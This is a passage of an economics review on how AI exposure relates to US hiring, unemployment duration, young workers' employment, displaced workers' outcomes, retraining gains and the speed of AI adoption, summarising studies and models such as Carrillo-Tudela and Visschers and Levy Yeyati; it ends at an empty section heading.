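In Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers's model, employers who expect AI to take over a kind of work cut hiring for it first, while people who already do the work mostly keep their jobs. US evidence since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is broadly similar. Unemployment has risen most in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly because people there take longer to find a new job. Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused, partly because the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply at about the same time.

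### Job finding and job loss by AI exposure

Ahn and Carollo measured both flows with the monthly Current Population Survey from January 2012 to May 2026. They sorted people into four groups by the AI exposure of their current or most recent occupation. The separation, job-finding and unemployment rates in the table are averages for the whole period.

| Share of tasks exposed | Typical occupations | Share of labor force | Separation rate | Job-finding rate | Unemployment rate | Rise in unemployment since late 2022 |
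|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | Cashiers, cooks, construction laborers | 34% | 2.0% | 27.7% | 7.6% | 0.4 points |
| 25–50% | Truck drivers, nurses, schoolteachers | 43% | 0.9% | 27.3% | 3.4% | 0.4 points |
| 50–75% | Secretaries, customer service staff, accountants | 19% | 0.8% | 24.0% | 3.9% | 0.6 points |
| 75% or more | Software developers, bookkeepers, data entry clerks | 4% | 0.8% | 24.4% | 3.7% | 1.4 points |

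People in exposed occupations lose their jobs less often than others but take longer to find new ones. Their unemployment rate normally moves less over the business cycle, so it is unusual for it to rise the most. Since the end of 2022, the job-finding rate has fallen most for the most exposed group. That group's separation rate has also risen slightly, but the difference from other groups is much smaller.

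The contrast is weaker if the count includes people with no recent work history, many of them new to the labor market. These people have no occupation to score, so Ahn and Carollo gave them the average exposure score of similar people with little work experience. Unemployment in the least exposed group then rises by 0.9 points instead of 0.4, still less than in the most exposed group.

AI adoption matters as well as exposure. Highly exposed workers in industries that have adopted a lot of AI make up about a quarter of the labor force, and their unemployment rate rose by slightly less than a percentage point. The rate rose by about half a point for highly exposed workers in industries that have adopted little AI, and their job-finding rate fell less. We would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, but the high-adoption industries include software, which hired heavily during the pandemic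 and may have been correcting for that.

Employed people also moved to new employers less often after 2022 in all four exposure groups. These moves began to recover in the second half of 2025, except in the most exposed group, where they kept falling. The survey asks people who stayed with their employer whether their activities at work have changed since the previous month. Until 2024 the share reporting a change was similar in all four groups, but from about 2025 it rose noticeably faster in the most exposed one. Some employers therefore seem to be giving exposed workers different tasks instead of replacing them.

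Wage growth also suggests weaker demand for these workers. Before language models, wages grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster for workers whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. That advantage has since roughly halved.

Ahn and Carollo also estimated each unemployed person's chance of finding a job from 2023 onward, adjusting for age, sex, education and market tightness in their occupation. Workers with high exposure and high adoption were 7.7 percentage points less likely to find a job in a given month than workers with low exposure and low adoption. Most of this gap probably predates 2023, since the average unadjusted gap for 2012 to 2026 is 5.6 points.

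The finding that AI has made job prospects more unequal comes from the same estimates and is weaker evidence than it seems. The predictions of people's chances in every year use one set of weights, estimated from 2023 onward. Because the weights are fixed, the predictions can become more unequal only if people's characteristics become more varied. AI adoption rose sharply in 2024 and 2025, so the growing inequality largely reflects that rise. The observed job-finding rates are better evidence that hiring changed.

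*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a Cleveland Fed commentary, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, especially among the young. Like the other regional Fed research, it finds that people in exposed occupations are taking longer to find new jobs but are not leaving their jobs any faster.

### Young workers in payroll records

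The largest effects appear among people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company, for a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people, and divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in data up to July 2025.

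Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job loss.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that hiring and separation rates have fallen since 2022 for workers of all ages. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed fifth, but hiring in the most exposed fifth fell relative to the least exposed. The fall in young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations therefore came from reduced hiring.

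The age limits help explain why the effect is concentrated among young workers. Almost everyone who was 22 to 25 in June 2026 was younger than 22 in November 2022, so this group consists mostly of people hired since then. Most workers in their forties already had jobs in 2022, so if employers cut hiring equally for all ages, employment would fall much faster among the young. The lack of a gap among older workers shows that they have kept their jobs, but it doesn't show that those who lose one can easily find another.

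Brynjolfsson and colleagues also separated occupations by how people use Claude. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks, but not in those where they mostly use Claude to help with their own work. A one-standard-deviation increase in the first kind of use was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for 22- to 25-year-olds, and the difference shrank steadily with age. This is some of the best evidence that AI itself is involved, though it doesn't establish the cause.

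ADP's clients, however, are larger than the average US firm, and more of their workers are in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a government survey of households. The survey's margin of error runs from no gap to a gap of 5.5 points, so the national effect in those years was probably smaller than the effect in the ADP data.

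The job-finding rate also misses much of the damage to young people's prospects because it covers only the unemployed. A student who goes straight from college to a job is never unemployed. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (2026), Atkinson and Yamco found that lower employment of young workers in exposed occupations comes mainly from a fall in these direct moves into work rather than from layoffs. The Dallas Fed reports that, among young people entering the most exposed occupations, the share who find a job in their first month instead of becoming unemployed has fallen by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023.

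*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) reports that Danish firms that adopt AI have also cut hiring rather than laid people off.

### Signs of layoffs

Unemployment insurance claims are a more direct sign of layoffs, since people file them soon after losing a job. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, linked California's claims to AI exposure. They found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026, and no statistically significant rise in these occupations' share of claims since before the pandemic.

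Unemployment claims from college-educated workers in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT's release and stayed high, while claims from workers with low exposure hardly changed. Claims from exposed workers also rose sharply in the San Francisco Bay Area and were especially high in the information and professional services industries. One would expect AI to replace workers first in this region and these industries, but technology companies that had grown fast in the pandemic were also cutting back there. Statewide, the three-month average of new claims from highly exposed occupations fell by 4.4% in September 2026, to about 49,900.

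In payroll records, a separation can be either a quit or a layoff. People quit less when other firms aren't hiring, so layoffs could rise a little while total separations fall.

Separation rates in exposed occupations are also so low that small changes in them matter for unemployment. For workers with high exposure and high adoption, the average separation rate is 0.7% and the average job-finding rate is 22.9%, which implies steady-state unemployment of 3.0%. Unemployment would reach 4.0% if the job-finding rate fell to about 17%, or if the separation rate rose to just 0.95%. Ahn and Carollo report that separations rose slightly among workers with high exposure in 2025 and 2026. Even an increase of 0.1 percentage points would eventually add about 0.4 points to these workers' unemployment rate, so job loss cannot be ruled out as a factor.

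### How much of the slowdown is due to AI

Hiring has also slowed for people whose work AI can't do, so Borovičková and Macaluso, economists at the Richmond Fed, asked how much of the total slowdown came from workers exposed to AI.

*Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) sorts people by how firmly attached they are to the labor market. About 55% of the population is almost always employed, and another 14% is also strongly attached but becomes unemployed more often. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the job-finding rate fell by 13 percentage points for the first group and 2 points for the second. In the Great Recession, it fell by 19 and 10 points. The recent slowdown has mostly hurt people with stable careers, whereas a normal recession hurts both groups.

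In the Richmond figures, job-finding rates of new entrants fell only modestly. This may be consistent with the payroll decline among young workers, because that decline is limited to exposed occupations, while the Richmond figures cover new entrants to all kinds of work. The Richmond figures also leave out graduates who would once have gone straight into a job without being unemployed.

Borovičková and Macaluso then calculated each group's contribution to the fall in the outflow rate, the share of unemployed people who leave unemployment in a month, whether for a job or to stop looking. The total rate is

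o = Σ ωᵢ × oᵢ

where ωᵢ is group i's share of the unemployed and oᵢ is its own outflow rate. A group whose rate falls a lot contributes little if few of the unemployed belong to it. Suppose exposed workers with stable careers are 15% of the unemployed and their outflow rate falls by 8 points, while the rate for everyone else falls by 3. The exposed group lowers the total by 1.2 points and the others by 2.55, so the exposed group accounts for about a third of the fall.

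The actual result in *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) is similar. Between July 2023 and March 2026, less-exposed workers accounted for about half of the fall in the outflow rate. Exposed workers with stable careers had the largest fall of any group but accounted for at most about a third of the total, because they make up a small share of the unemployed. Changes in the mix of unemployed people explained less than 3% of the total.

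AI's own part could be smaller than a third. In the example, the exposed group's fall of 8 points includes the 3 points that everyone else experienced, so only 5 are specific to exposed workers. Those 5 points account for 0.75 of the total fall of 3.75 points, or a fifth. AI's part could also be larger, if displaced clerks who apply for jobs in shops and warehouses make it harder for other people to find work there. The calculation can't show this, because it includes any such effect in the general slowdown.

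Ahn and Carollo's figures give much the same answer. Total unemployment rose by 0.7 points between November 2022 and May 2026. Workers with high exposure and high adoption, at 24% of the labor force and with a rise of slightly under a point, account for about a third of that. If their unemployment had risen by only 0.4 points, as it did for workers with low exposure and low adoption, total unemployment would have risen by about a fifth less. (Ahn and Carollo separately estimate that language models have raised the natural rate of unemployment by about 0.2 points, with a wide margin of error.)

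### Interest rates

Between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive for firms, so they hire less. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, economists at Google, argue that this explains the slump better than AI does. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) reports that they found employment in exposed occupations began falling months before ChatGPT came out. They add that new workers usually suffer most in a slowdown, because hiring stops and fewer people quit.

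Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), using monthly records of unemployment insurance recipients from 2015 to October 2025. Workers in exposed occupations were usually 20% to 80% less likely to receive benefits than workers in unexposed ones. This gap began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. In the most exposed occupations, the number of recipients relative to employment rose before ChatGPT's release and then leveled off.

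Frank and colleagues then found that the advantage shrank when interest rates rose. After controlling for this, they found no significant additional effect on exposed occupations in the period after ChatGPT's release. Without this control, the same test would have shown a large effect of AI. They also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onward were less likely than earlier graduates to start in exposed jobs. This gap also opened before ChatGPT's release. Graduates whose courses covered more material that language models can handle found work faster after the release.

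Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the decline started early but think its first part only reversed a pandemic boom. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, when office work could continue from home. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall returned it to its 2018–19 level by November 2022, and the rest took it below that level.

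They also tested several other explanations by allowing for differences between occupations. The table shows how much more slowly employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Differences between occupations taken into account | Employment gap | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | ±7.1 |
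| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | ±8.0 |
| Remote work | −15.2 points | ±9.0 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points | ±10.4 |
| All three | −8.0 points | ±11.2 |

Accounting for sensitivity to interest rates makes almost no difference, partly because the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. But the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. Tucker, whose work Meng and Chen (2026) summarize in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, estimates that monetary policy explains up to a quarter of a 12.4% fall in employment among 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries.

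Adjusting for college education weakens the result most, halving the gap and leaving an estimate that could be zero. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and graduates may have had a harder time for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But AI may be good at exactly what college teaches, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as a range. They also find a similar gap in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, which supports AI as the cause.

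Graduates' problems also have causes that predate ChatGPT. A Cleveland Fed analysis quoted in Conversable Economist's *are the entry level jobs drying up for young adults* (2025) concluded that AI cannot explain the decades-long decline in their job-finding rate. Meng and Chen report that young workers in exposed occupations also lost ground relative to others around the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions.

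The studies disagree partly because they measure different people. Frank and colleagues' unemployment insurance records mostly cover experienced workers, since many new graduates can't claim benefits. The number of recipients rises when more people lose jobs and when they stay unemployed longer, so an increase could come from either. The records also contain only one sharp rise in interest rates, which overlaps with ChatGPT's release, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

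If high interest rates were the main cause, the gap should have stopped growing once rates peaked and then fell. Among young workers in the ADP data, it kept widening through June 2026. However, Ahn and Carollo found that job finding and market tightness recovered somewhat in the first half of 2026 for workers with high exposure and high adoption. The evidence suggests that interest rates contributed to the slowdown in 2022 and 2023 but do not fully explain why hiring of young people in exposed occupations has continued to lag.

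### Studies that find no effect

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. A spike would be expected if AI were making it much harder to start a career. They used Current Population Survey data up to August 2026 and compared that summer with the four previous ones, because these graduates' unemployment is always highest from June to August. They also found no significant increase relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result held when they added graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, which raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points.

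This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026 but weaker evidence against a gradual decline, because hiring in exposed occupations had already slowed during most of the comparison years. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but became a waiter also counts as employed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that the survey's samples are too small to give reliable results for young people in particular occupations. *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith 2026), a Dallas Fed article, concludes that generative AI has reduced demand for positions in which it can do tasks more efficiently than people.

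Several other studies, covering workers of all ages, found no clear difference in employment between more and less exposed occupations. Meng and Chen calculated how much job loss would be consistent with these results. In surveys, US workers report spending 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours as a result, or about 0.36 hours per hour of use. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, an occupation where AI use took up 10% of working time would lose roughly 3.6% of its jobs.

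Meng and Chen then re-estimated a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale and found that its margin of error allows for job losses of up to about 3.9% in such an occupation. A second comparison allows for losses of up to 4.5%, where turning every hour saved into lost jobs would mean a loss of 3.5%. The studies found no effect, but their results are compatible both with no job losses and with employers having turned every hour saved into lost jobs. The calculation assumes that employment responds to AI use in the same way in every occupation, and Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing the results. But AI use still takes up so few working hours that even if every hour saved became lost jobs, the effect would be hard to see in total employment.

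### Fewer hires without more layoffs

In the US data that Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers used, the separation rate and the job-finding rate varied by similar percentages over the business cycle. Their model reproduces much of this because a fall in productivity immediately makes some existing jobs unprofitable and lowers the value of new ones. By contrast, since 2022 hiring has slowed while separations have stayed low and, for young workers, fallen.

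An expected fall in the value of exposed work fits this pattern better than a current fall, because it discourages hiring without making existing jobs unprofitable, whereas a current fall would cause layoffs straight away. Employers' comments support this. In the Federal Reserve's January 2026 survey of business conditions, one IT services firm said it had paused hiring while it considered using AI instead, and Axios reports that employers generally cite AI more often as a reason to hold off on hiring than as a reason for layoffs.

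However, the model can't fully explain a hiring freeze. In the model, firms post no vacancies for a type of worker only when a job with that worker has no value, and then existing jobs of that kind end too. Hiring in the model can slow a lot without many layoffs, but it can't stop completely while employers keep their current workers.

Uncertainty could explain the difference, because it may be leading employers to delay hiring. Ahn and Carollo suggest that firms may be unsure about both the economy and what AI will be able to do. An employer who hires someone and then finds that software can do the job has wasted the training costs and may owe severance, so it makes sense to wait. Only workers wait in the model, where firms have little reason to because filling a job costs them only about a third of a week's output.

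Another explanation is that the activities within existing jobs are changing. An employer who gives current staff new tasks may never advertise the next opening, so an occupation can shrink without layoffs as people leave. If most employers are doing this, fewer layoffs may follow than the model would predict. But if employers are mainly waiting to see what AI can do, layoffs could rise once they are confident that it can replace their staff. Fairlie and Wu also note that firms often cut hiring before they cut existing staff.

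So far, most unemployed people from exposed occupations probably lost or left their jobs for ordinary reasons rather than because of AI, then found fewer openings when they looked for new ones. Others finished college and never got a first job in the occupation they had trained for. Layoff counts miss both groups, and unemployment insurance often does not cover the second.

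## How long displaced workers stay jobless and where they find work

Workers laid off from AI-exposed occupations take about a month longer to find a new job than other laid-off workers, according to an October 2026 Goldman Sachs analysis. The analysis uses the Displaced Worker Supplement, a US government survey of what happened to people who lost a job in the past three years.

### Goldman's comparison

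Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei found that workers displaced from exposed jobs since 2025 were about 10 percentage points more likely than other displaced workers to be unemployed a year later (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, Fortune). Exposed workers aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, and those under 35 took about three weeks longer. The younger workers also held fewer temporary jobs before returning to full-time work.

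The 10-point gap is larger than a one-month delay would suggest. If everyone in a group has the same chance of finding work each month, 11% are still jobless after a year when spells average six months, and 16% when they average seven. The 10-point gap therefore suggests that a minority of exposed workers have very long spells while the rest lose little time. Some may also have found a job within the year and lost it again.

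Mei considers both effects similar in size to those of earlier waves of technology. Goldman's study of those waves tracked more than 20,000 people through their careers (Fortune, April 2026). Workers displaced from occupations that technology was shrinking took about a month longer to find a job than other displaced workers, and their pay fell by over 3% more. Many moved into more routine work. In later years their earnings grew more slowly, and they were more likely to become unemployed again. Over ten years, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as the others.

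There is much less evidence on AI. Goldman's sample has more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025, but it combines five survey rounds of about 3,000 people each. The latest round probably includes only hundreds of people who lost exposed jobs, so the two-week difference between age groups could be due to chance.

The one-year figure is also hard to reconcile with the interview dates. The latest interviews took place in January 2026, when almost nobody laid off since the start of 2025 had been out of their old job for a full year. The figure probably includes people who lost jobs in 2023 and 2024, years that Goldman also counts as part of the first wave.

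Some of the delay may have nothing to do with AI. At the average job-finding rates Ahn and Carollo report for 2012 to 2026, unemployment lasts about 4.1 months for the most exposed workers and 3.6 for the least exposed. If Goldman's one-month delay is the difference between the two groups since 2025, about half of it may be the usual gap.

### What the official survey shows

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counts 7.4 million people who lost jobs from 2023 to 2025 because their workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or their employer abolished their position. The total excludes people who quit, were self-employed or lost a seasonal job, and graduates who never had a job. The previous survey, for 2021 to 2023, counted 6.3 million displaced workers.

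Interviewers do not ask whether AI caused a job loss, so Goldman's exposed group mixes people whose work was taken over by software with people whose employers were cutting costs for other reasons. Employers, however, gave AI as the reason for about 21% of the job cuts they announced in the first nine months of 2026, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Lichtenberg cites. An employer may prefer to blame AI rather than admit that it hired too many people.

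By January 2026, 67.6% of all displaced workers had a job again. The table shows how this varied with the occupation they had lost.

| Occupation of lost job | Working | Unemployed | Not looking for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| All displaced workers | 67.6% | 19.3% | 13.1% |
| Office and administrative support | 65.8% | 27.8% | 6.4% |
| Sales | 72.1% | 14.6% | 13.2% |
| Management, business and finance | 71.0% | 19.9% | 9.1% |
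| Professional | 71.6% | 15.5% | 12.9% |
| Factory production | 61.8% | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| Transportation and material moving | 58.3% | 23.6% | 18.1% |

Displaced office workers, many of whom do highly exposed work, have the highest unemployment in the table, but they are almost as likely to be back at work as displaced workers overall. Their unemployment is high mostly because few have stopped looking for work, whereas many factory workers and drivers have. Professional workers, whose jobs are also often exposed, do better than average. The table therefore shows no general disadvantage for exposed workers, but its groups are broad, so workers in particular occupations such as programming could still be doing worse.

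Displaced workers' chances of finding a new job depend more on age than on occupation. Among those who had held their old job for at least three years, 72.9% of people aged 25 to 54 were working again, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6% of those 65 and over. Most of the gap between the two younger groups comes from people leaving the labor force. In the 25 to 54 group, 9.0% were no longer looking for work, compared with 20.8% in the 55 to 64 group. The shares who were unemployed were closer, at 18.1% and 21.8%.

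Among long-tenured workers in the same survey who had lost a full-time job and were working again, about 82% had another full-time job with an employer, 10% worked part time and 8% mostly worked for themselves. About 49% of those back in full-time jobs earned at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey. More than a quarter had taken a pay cut of 20% or more.

AI is unlikely to explain most of this drop. About 44% of former manufacturing workers had regained their old pay, compared with about 57% of workers from professional and business services, which are much more exposed to AI. Pay across the economy also rose faster from 2021 to 2023, which made it easier to match an old salary.

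### Long-term unemployment without a recession

The number of Americans unemployed for 27 weeks or longer rose from 1.2 million in August 2022 to 1.9 million in August 2025. Since then they have made up 1.0% to 1.2% of the labor force, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026). This rate is moderate compared with past downturns.

The long-term unemployed have become a larger share of all unemployed people since early 2023. By spring 2026 they were about a quarter, according to Demos' *Looking Under the Hood*. This share has risen after past recessions, but this time there was no recession.

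The increase is largest among mid-career workers with at least four years of college. Of those who are unemployed, 29% have been looking for work for six months or more, up from 22% in 2018–19. That share is also higher than it was at the point after the Great Recession when long-term unemployment was as common across the whole labor force as it is now. Among older workers without a four-year degree, the share has fallen by 5 to 6 percentage points since 2018–19.

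Graduates' longer job searches fit what an AI shock would look like, because language models mostly affect the kind of work graduates do. But the Minneapolis Fed grouped people by age and education, not by occupation, and slow hiring would also lengthen graduates' searches. The hiring rate in late 2025 was close to its lowest since 2013, apart from one month in the pandemic (Horwich 2025, *Off the sidelines and into the low-hire economy*).

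### How this compares with the model

In Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers's model, experienced workers wait longer because they would lose their skill if they switched occupation. Goldman finds a longer delay for workers over 35, which fits the model. But age is a poor measure of experience, since a 45-year-old may have entered an occupation two years ago, and employers may also prefer younger applicants. Goldman's history of earlier technologies fits better, because people who had spent less time in the job they lost recovered more of their pay. Mei attributes this to skills that were less specific to one occupation.

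In the model, as in US data for 1983 to 2014, unemployed workers who change occupation (movers) also have longer spells than those who don't (stayers). If AI pushed more people to switch, the average spell would lengthen, but that alone would not explain Goldman's result. Movers' spells were 0.9 months longer than stayers' in recessions, and 44% of the unemployed were already movers. Even if every worker from an exposed job became a mover, the average would rise by only about half a month (0.56 × 0.9). A delay of a full month would also require longer spells among people who would have switched anyway, or among those who returned to their old occupation.

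No published result shows how many displaced workers return to their old occupation. This is the most important gap, because the model's explanation of why workers wait depends on such returns. If AI has permanently removed the work, fewer people should return than after a recession, and most of those who wait should not get that work back. Researchers could check this with the Displaced Worker Supplement, which records workers' lost and current occupations, but they would first have to correct for errors in how occupations are coded.

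The model only partly matches what happens to pay after a switch. Movers in the model start at the lowest skill level and take years to climb back, and earnings in Goldman's history also stayed low for years. But the model moves too many clerical and sales workers up into professional work, whereas the workers in Goldman's history tended to move down into more routine jobs. The model would therefore probably understate how much a displaced office worker loses.

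The rise in long-term unemployment is harder to explain with the model. Some rise is unsurprising, since total unemployment is up 0.7 points from its very low level of late 2022, and in US data the long-term share rises with total unemployment. But in the model, only a fall in everyone's productivity can cause such a rise, and that would normally mean a recession. A shock confined to graduates' occupations would produce the observed pattern more easily, especially since professional workers in the model have almost no way to leave cognitive work.

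These comparisons don't show whether people chose to wait, which affects what help they need. Better information about other occupations might help someone who has applied only for accounting jobs more than someone who has already applied for other kinds of work.

### Who can switch, and whether training helps

In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) estimated how well workers in 356 US occupations could cope with losing their jobs. Their index combines savings, age, how transferable workers' skills are and how many jobs are nearby, according to a Brookings summary. Occupations with high AI exposure tend to score well. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt.

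Another 6.1 million people, 4.2% of the workforce covered, work in occupations with high exposure to AI and low capacity to adapt, mostly clerical and administrative jobs. This matches the official survey, in which displaced office workers have the highest unemployment. Goldman's historical analysis also supports including age and transferable skills in the index.

But workers with a high capacity to adapt can still be jobless for a long time. Savings let people hold out for a better job, and in the waiting-and-switching model a higher income while jobless makes people wait longer. That may be one reason mid-career graduates, who should score well on the index, now make up a larger share of the long-term unemployed. The index also describes an occupation's workers on average, so it misses people who differ from that average, such as a 58-year-old programmer with no savings.

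Even people with useful skills may need a license or certificate to change occupations. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) project that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may have to find a new occupation. They estimate that only one in seven could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining, because about 85% of growing jobs require credentials. In the model, these requirements correspond to a higher cost of switching.

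Training could lower that cost. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) studies government-funded job training in the United States. The revised version covers 1.9 million periods of training from 2012 to 2024 and compares trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. Before 2020, training raised the earnings of people from highly exposed occupations by about $1,000 a quarter. By 2022–2024 the gain was about $3,000 a quarter, or $12,000 a year. The gain for people from less exposed occupations was high throughout.

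The gain came mainly from moves into less exposed occupations and, to a lesser extent, from courses that teach skills for working with AI. According to the abstract of the 2025 version, reprinted on the blog Marginal Revolution (2025), exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who took more general training. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues still estimated that workers in 25% to 40% of occupations earn more after moving to more AI-intensive work.

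These results may overstate the gain from training, because people who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who ask only for job-search help, and matching on recorded characteristics cannot remove that difference. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that customer service representative, cashier and office clerk were among the most common occupations of the exposed trainees. Ahn and Carollo put cashiers in their least exposed group, so some of the gain may come from people leaving shop work that language models hardly affect.

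In the 2025 version, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues found that the positive returns to training in every group came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were struggling to fill jobs. They suggest that a training certificate may count for more when employers have to consider a wider range of applicants. When hiring is as slow as it was in late 2025, workers may gain much less from the same course, and a large wave of displaced workers would also have to compete for places.

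## How the speed of AI adoption affects reallocation

When firms adopt AI faster, more displaced workers need retraining at the same time, and training courses have a limited number of places. A recession also puts many people out of work at once, but hiring recovers when it ends, and more than half of the unemployed go back to the kind of work they did before. Firms rarely reverse AI adoption. Once a firm has moved its invoicing to software, for example, the people who did it by hand have to find other work.

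### The same automation at two speeds

Levy Yeyati fixes how much work AI eventually takes over and changes only how long that takes. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve,

da/dt = κ × a × (1 − a)

where a is the share of the eventual automation that has already happened and κ sets the speed. Growth is slow at first because few firms use the technology, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again once few firms are left to adopt it. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/κ years. On the slow path κ is 0.3 and this takes 14.6 years. On the fast path κ is 1 and it takes 4.4.

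In the model AI eventually automates 35% of all work, and each 1% of work automated displaces 1% of the workforce. The share of the workforce displaced per year is therefore

Φ = 0.35 × κ × a × (1 − a)

The product of the last two terms is largest at the halfway point, where it equals 1/4, so the peak is 0.35 × κ/4. That is 2.6% of the workforce a year on the slow path and 8.75% on the fast one, or about 4.5 million and 15 million people in a US labor force of roughly 170 million. For comparison, the official survey's total of 7.4 million displaced workers for 2023 to 2025 is about 2.5 million a year from all causes.

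Displaced workers then retrain for jobs elsewhere. The number who succeed each year is

M = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

U is the number of displaced workers still in the queue, and Z is the most people the economy can move into new work in a year. ρ is the rate at which displaced workers would move into new work if there were no queue. Levy Yeyati takes ρ from records of government-funded training, which give 1.26 a year, or about nine and a half months per person. The main value of Z is 2.6% of the workforce a year, equal to peak displacement on the slow path.

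| Displaced workers in the queue (share of workforce) | Moving into new jobs each year | Average wait if the queue stays that long |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Almost none | 9.5 months |
| 1% | 1.0% | 12 months |
| 5% | 2.4% | 25 months |
| 10% | 2.6% | 46 months |

When the queue grows from 5% to 10%, hardly any more people get through, so the wait nearly doubles.

A displaced worker in the model gets a chance, on average about once every three and a half years, to leave the labor force for good with some support, such as disability benefits or early retirement. Workers take it if it is worth more to them than staying in the queue. A longer queue and lower pay in the sector that takes displaced workers both make staying less attractive. If 20% of the workforce has moved into that sector, pay there is about 16% lower than at the start.

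Under these estimates, the choice to leave is very sensitive to the value of staying. About 12% of workers who get the chance leave when staying is worth 10.4 years of average earnings, compared with 88% when it is worth 9.5 years.

| | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10% to 90% of adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Peak displacement per year | 2.6% of workforce | 8.75% |
| People displaced between 10% and 90% | 28% of workforce | 28% |
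| Most who could move into new work in that time | 38% of workforce | 12% |
| Displaced workers who leave the labor force for good | 8% | 26% |
| The same, if capacity is half as large | 24% | 45% |

Levy Yeyati calibrated the exit decision so that the slow path would match the 8% in the 2024 Displaced Worker Supplement, which is the approximate share of displaced workers who had left the labor force after finding some work or claiming unemployment benefits. The survey records people's status on one date, so some of them may have returned later. The 26% is the model's prediction, and it depends on how strongly people respond when staying in the labor force becomes less worthwhile. Levy Yeyati takes that response from a study of the Great Recession, which found that ten extra weeks of benefits cut the monthly chance that a long-term unemployed person would stop looking for work by about half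 a percentage point. The model also assumes that a quarter of such exits are permanent.

### When faster adoption pays for itself

Faster adoption also brings AI's productivity gains forward. For the fast path to increase total output on balance, AI has to raise output per worker by 12.0% by the time adoption is complete. About 8 points of this offset the lost work of people who leave the labor force, and nearly 4 offset the extra time others spend without a job. But people who leave also gain free time, which Levy Yeyati values at 58% of the earnings they give up. Counting that free time reduces the 8 points to 3.4, so output per worker has to rise by only 7.2% for welfare to break even.

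The paper uses three outside estimates of the gain, 1.4%, 4.1% and 9.4%. Only the highest passes the welfare test, and none passes the output test.

These estimates look low for the amount of automation the model assumes. If wages are 60% of costs, the 31.5% of work that AI takes over after the 10% starting point accounts for about 19% of costs. As a rough rule, software that did this work 38% more cheaply than people would raise productivity by 7.2%, and software that did it at a tenth of the cost would raise it by 17%. If AI can do a third of all work cheaply, the total gains from the fast path could exceed the losses, though displaced workers would bear most of the losses and might see little of the gain.

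The break-even gain also depends on the share of work AI eventually takes over. It falls to 3.8% if that share is 25% and rises to 9.9% if it is 45%.

### The cost to other people in the queue

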